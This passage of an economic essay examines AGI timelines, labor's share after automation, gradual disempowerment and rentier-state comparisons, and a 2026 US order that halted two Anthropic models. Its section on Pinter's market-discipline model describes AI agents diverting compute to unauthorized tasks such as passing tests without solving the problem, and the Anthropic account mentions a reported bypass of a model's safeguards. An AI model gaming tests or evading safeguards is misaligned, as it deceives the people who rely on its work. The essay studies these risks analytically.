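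Assuming that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, is 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 percent gives rough overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

This milestone falls short of AI that can do all useful work, because it leaves out physical jobs. The limit on cost matters less, because if the price of AI keeps falling by 90 percent a year, AI that costs five times as much as a human worker will be cheaper than that worker within nine months.

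An early result suggests that the same panel may have expected too little progress in the near term. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for one model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The panel also expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than it had expected the previous summer, with superforecasters changing their views the most.

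*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier still. That forecast includes a narrower milestone, AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

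Even if the panel was too cautious about software tasks, it may not be equally wrong about every office job. A forecaster can test how much such an error would matter by moving all the experts' dates ten years earlier. The chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2031 then rises from well under 20 percent to about 25 percent, and the chance by 2056 from about 50 to about 60 percent. The adjustment changes the five-year forecast more, because AGI within five years is no longer a remote possibility and needs its own plan.

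### Forecasts for five years and for thirty

For the next five years, the main forecast should still rest on the η-versus-σ test and a list of tasks that AI may take over. Forecasters should add a second scenario in which AI matches professionals in nearly all office work, and give it a probability of perhaps 10 to 25 percent. That range is a judgment based on the survey and on the chance that its predicted dates are too late.

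Limited compute could reduce the damage to wages in that scenario, but nobody knows by how much. If AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year for five years from early 2026, it reaches about 4 × 10^24 operations per second. If matching a human brain takes 10^18 operations per second, that much compute, running day and night, could replace about 17 million full-time workers. If it takes 10^16, it could replace 1.7 billion. With the higher requirement, AI would spread slowly and pay would adjust gradually, but with the lower one, many people's labor could stop being scarce within a year or two. The most useful figure to track is the compute AI needs to finish a day of ordinary office work, because it replaces estimates based on the brain with a measurement.

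A thirty-year forecast should give separate results for a world where many tasks still need people and one where AI can do nearly everything, rather than use a single σ for both. It should give each world a roughly even chance. In the first, wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In the second, the upper limit on the labor share depends on α and the growth of compute, as the next table shows for 2056.

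| Compute to replace one person | Limit if compute grows 1.4-fold a year | Limit if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 10^18 | 89% | Almost 0% |

A limit of 89 percent is too high to constrain labor's share, which could stay large even after AGI if compute grows slowly and α is high. If compute keeps growing at its recent rate, labor's share becomes negligible under both brain estimates. Strong, lasting demand for human-made services would raise the figures in both columns, because it would contradict Restrepo's first premise. Without that demand, most people's income would have to come from owning capital or from public transfers.

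A forecaster could reasonably expect the translation company's three sworn translators to have paid work in 2031 if the law still requires their signatures. The law matters even more for 2056, when AI will probably be able to do everything in their job except sign. Their pay will then depend on whether the law still requires anyone to buy a human signature.

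## Counting the leverage people hold as owners, buyers and voters

In a democracy, voters choose the government that makes the law requiring a human signature. The sworn translators could therefore keep some leverage after the company stops needing their work. People can also influence AI-driven production by owning part of it or choosing what to buy.

| Source of leverage | Who holds it | How concentrated is it? | Does it depend on people's labor? |
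|---|---|---|---|
| Owning compute or shares | Investors, founders, pension funds and some states | Highly, since a minority of households owns most shares and a few firms control most advanced compute | Not for existing owners, but most other people can only buy shares out of their wages |
| Choosing what to buy | Anyone with money to spend | As much as income and wealth | Yes, for people who live on wages |
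| Voting | Adult citizens of democracies | Very little | Not legally, though governments may respect votes less if they no longer need the voters' work |
| Power to license, tax or halt AI | Officials in the few countries where AI companies and data centers operate | Highly | Partly, because officials need people to carry out their orders until AI can do it |

Owning shares brings income more reliably than control. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Someone with $10,000 of its shares at that price would own about a hundred-millionth of the company, with a claim on its profits but no real say in what it builds. A pension fund with millions of members could have a say, but its managers would decide how to use it.

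### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A company that treats its staff badly loses workers, and a government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue and soldiers. This need protects people even where they have no formal say. If AI does the work and staffs the army, and taxes on its profits fund the state, an institution loses much less by mistreating people.

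Votes and consumer choice would still exist, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken too. Companies that grow rich from AI can influence laws and culture, and competition pushes firms and states to drop human oversight that slows them down. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would not fully solve the problem, because people would come to rely on a state that no longer relied on them.

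*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The process might stop if a government halted development partway, or if people resisted while employers still needed them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state funded by AI revenue to a rentier state, which is funded by a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Suppose schooling costs a government $50,000 per child and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $300,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $90,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $50,000, the government gets back only $15,000, less than the schooling cost. Drago and Laine expect governments in that position to spend less on schools, infrastructure and welfare.

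They think this "intelligence curse" would be worse than the problems of oil states. Oil runs out eventually, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need officials and soldiers, whom AI could replace.

### What happened in countries that live on resources

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, while about 73.5 percent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Countries that get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources can have very different living standards, although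 Norway also earns far more per person.

Drago and Laine take a fairer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

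Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect most threats early and use cheap drones against an uprising. A ruler who had bought off the population could also return to repression later.

Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided this. Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse.

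Other researchers doubt that oil generally harms democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find that any effect is overwhelmingly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, the evidence disappears once they correct for survivorship bias, the distortion from studying only the cases that lasted. The US and Canada industrialized partly on resource revenue and stayed democratic. Mexico and Indonesia were major oil producers when they became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner think that political institutions, and the groups a regime relies on for support, explain much of the difference between countries. In some regions, oil may even have helped new democracies survive.

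This research is a good reason not to assume that AI revenue will make a democracy neglect its citizens. It is weaker evidence about a state that needs nobody's work, because no such state has existed.

Oil money often goes straight to the state, but AI profits go mostly to private companies, so a government has to be able to tax those companies to collect a share. That need could keep tax authorities and courts strong, or it could give the companies a reason to capture the government.

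### Can property and law outlast economic need?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies to Kulveit and colleagues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition does not require anyone to give AI property, since an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, those wages could fall to the cost of running them, because it is easy to make more of them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent.

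The author also asks how the leaders of the main AI companies and states would lose control if their AI advisers told them the truth, since they would see the danger coming and be few enough to agree on a response. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned with human intentions is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

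If that is right, humanity as a whole keeps its leverage, but most individuals may lose theirs. Someone with no capital would depend on the law, which can protect people whose work nobody needs. Democracies, for example, pay pensions to tens of millions of retired people, who vote, and younger voters expect to retire too. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also expresses doubt that representation depends much on taxation.

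Pensioners are only a partial test, because working people pay for most pensions and expect the same treatment later. A forecaster could get better evidence by checking whether governments become more or less generous to people without work as taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages.

### Who the buyers are

Buyers still determine what sells, whoever or whatever makes it, but their influence depends on how much money they have. In a hypothetical economy, 100 people earn equal wages and spend their whole income, and 10 of them also own all the capital. The economy then grows tenfold while the labor share falls from 60 to 5 percent, as it could in Restrepo's model.

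| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spending by the 90 people without capital | 54 | 45 |
| Spending by the 10 owners | 46 | 955 |
| Share of spending by people without capital | 54% | 4.5% |

Companies would still sell food and films to the 90, but they would have much more reason to design products for the 10. A boycott by all 90 could once have cost companies more than half their sales, and now it would cost them less than a twentieth.

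Buyers also need not be people. Korinek models AI agents with demands of their own, and firms could also buy things to pursue their own goals. Some business purchases still depend on human demand, though. When a cloud provider buys chips to run a translation service, the money ultimately comes from someone who wants a translation. Production stops depending on human buyers only if firms keep reinvesting their income in further growth, or if AI systems spend that income on goals no person chose. Drago and Laine expect that much of the economy could eventually run this way.

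AI could then price people out of necessities. If land makes up 20 percent of the cost of food and AI-run firms bid its price up fivefold, food becomes 80 percent more expensive, even if nobody's income has changed. In Korinek's model, any of three conditions could protect people from this:

- Property rights reserve enough resources for them.
- AI agents need some product that takes human labor to make.
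- AI agents do not need the inputs that people's consumption depends on.

AI that can do all useful work would rule out the second condition, and both people and data centers need land and energy. Property rights are therefore the most realistic protection, but people would need a state willing to enforce them.

AI systems could weaken human demand even while people still legally own all the money. If people let AI agents shop and invest for them, and the agents do this badly or favor their developers, spending can drift away from what people want.

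### Does competition keep AI working for people?

A firm whose AI wastes computing on something useless earns less, so competition might be expected to keep AI on task. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models how far this works. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing performance tests without solving the problem behind them. It chooses the split that maximizes

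m × profit + score on the unauthorized task

where m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms at once. Three effects follow:

1. When agents divert more computing, firms have less useful AI for people to work with. They want fewer workers, and wages fall.
2. Useful AI is now scarcer and labor is cheaper, so each remaining unit of useful AI earns more profit. This discourages further diversion, and Pinter calls it price discipline.
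3. Diversion also makes the disaster more likely. That lowers m but not the agent's score, so useful work becomes less attractive and agents divert more.

If the third effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either of two very different levels of diversion. The table uses Pinter's illustrative settings, in which the disaster destroys 99 percent of output. The last two rows follow from the model's formulas.

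| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of the disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Expected human consumption (100 = no diversion) | 86 | 1.5 |

Pinter chose these settings to show that two outcomes are possible, not because the settings are likely. To find plausible values, Pinter asked leading AI models. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion "for now." This is weak evidence, since the models were in effect estimating how badly systems like themselves behave, and their more pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses.

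Competition can restrain misaligned AI, but not reliably, because each firm ignores the risk that its own AI creates for everyone else. Part of the restraint works through lower wages. If firms no longer hired anyone, that part would disappear, and only the rising value of scarce AI services would remain to restrain it.

Even perfect market discipline would ensure only that AI works for its owners' profit. The model assigns all wages and profits to people but does not track which people receive them. In the example with 100 people, AI could serve the market while directing almost all production to 10 of them.

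### How the US government withdrew two AI models

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a state can stop an AI product. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the US and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

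The department used export control law, which lets it impose a license requirement by letter, without public consultation. It had often sent such letters to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein calls this order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the order's breadth as unprecedented.

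The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

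Very few people took part in the decision. Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review.

In late June, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Fable was available worldwide again by July 1. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future models before release and work with the government and other companies on common standards for judging such weaknesses.

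A government held this leverage, not workers or the public. Anthropic had said the Fable model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and those users had no say in losing it or getting it back. Voters had no direct say either, and people outside the US could not vote for the officials responsible. The order didn't depend on anyone withholding work or money, so a government could issue a similar one after AI had replaced most workers.

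The government's position was strong partly because a short ban did it little harm, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A long ban would have harmed both more, since it could have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry, as Rozenshtein notes. If a state came to rely on AI companies for a third of its revenue, halting them would hurt its own budget, and its threat to do so would be less credible.

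Public rules would give voters more influence over this power, because voters can hardly judge how officials use it if they can't read the rules. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. But the administration reportedly finalized a framework for advanced models in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only." The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

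### Policies that could replace labor leverage

| Policy | What people would gain | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wider ownership of capital | Income and spending power without a job | Whoever manages the assets holds the control |
| Taxes on compute | Public money that grows with AI use | Companies can move abroad, and a badly aimed tax can do harm |
| Mandatory human decision rights | A say in specific decisions, such as dismissals or the use of force | Competitors without the rule may be faster and cheaper |

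#### Wider ownership

Suppose a public fund owned 20 percent of the capital in the 100-person economy and paid everyone an equal dividend. After the boom, capital earns 950, so the fund pays out 190. The 90 people without capital of their own would have 216 to spend instead of 45, and their share of spending would rise from 4.5 percent to about 22 percent.

People who own assets through a public fund would depend on the fund's managers and on the government that appoints them. Giving people shares directly would avoid this, but many might sell early because they needed the money, and small shareholders rarely control a company. Buying the fund's assets before a boom is much cheaper than buying them afterward, and taking them from existing owners requires political power that people may no longer have.

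#### Taxes on compute

A tax on compute would raise little today. A 10 percent tax on renting an H100 chip, at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, is 20 cents an hour. It would raise about $35 billion a year, or roughly $4 for each person in the world, if charged around the clock on the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates. Revenue could become large if compute keeps growing, but by then companies would have more reason to move data centers to countries without the tax. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxes AI to pay its citizens an income could fall behind its rivals.

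In the simplest version of Pinter's model, firms can install too much AI, and a small coordinated cut makes people better off. But in a two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises human welfare, while a charge in the other lowers it. Limiting AI in one industry can change prices so that AI in another diverts more. A uniform tax is therefore a better tool for raising money than for making AI safer.

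#### Human decision rights

A legal right to decide gives people leverage even when AI's judgment is cheaper than theirs. Like legally required review, that right can become a formality if one person has to approve thousands of cases. Resisting the competitive pressure to drop such rights would take coordination on an unprecedented scale, according to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

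*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects for a different reason. If AI is well aligned and decides better than people do, forcing people to decide could produce worse results for everyone. A narrower rule would let AI make most decisions but leave people the power to replace it, change its goals or shut it down. This rule would slow decisions less, so competitors would gain less by ignoring it.

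All three policies depend on a government that keeps enforcing them, so their timing matters. Norway had courts, a free press and an honest civil service before it had oil money. Voters who want similar protection from AI have a better chance of getting it while employers and governments still need their work, because they can then strike as well as vote.
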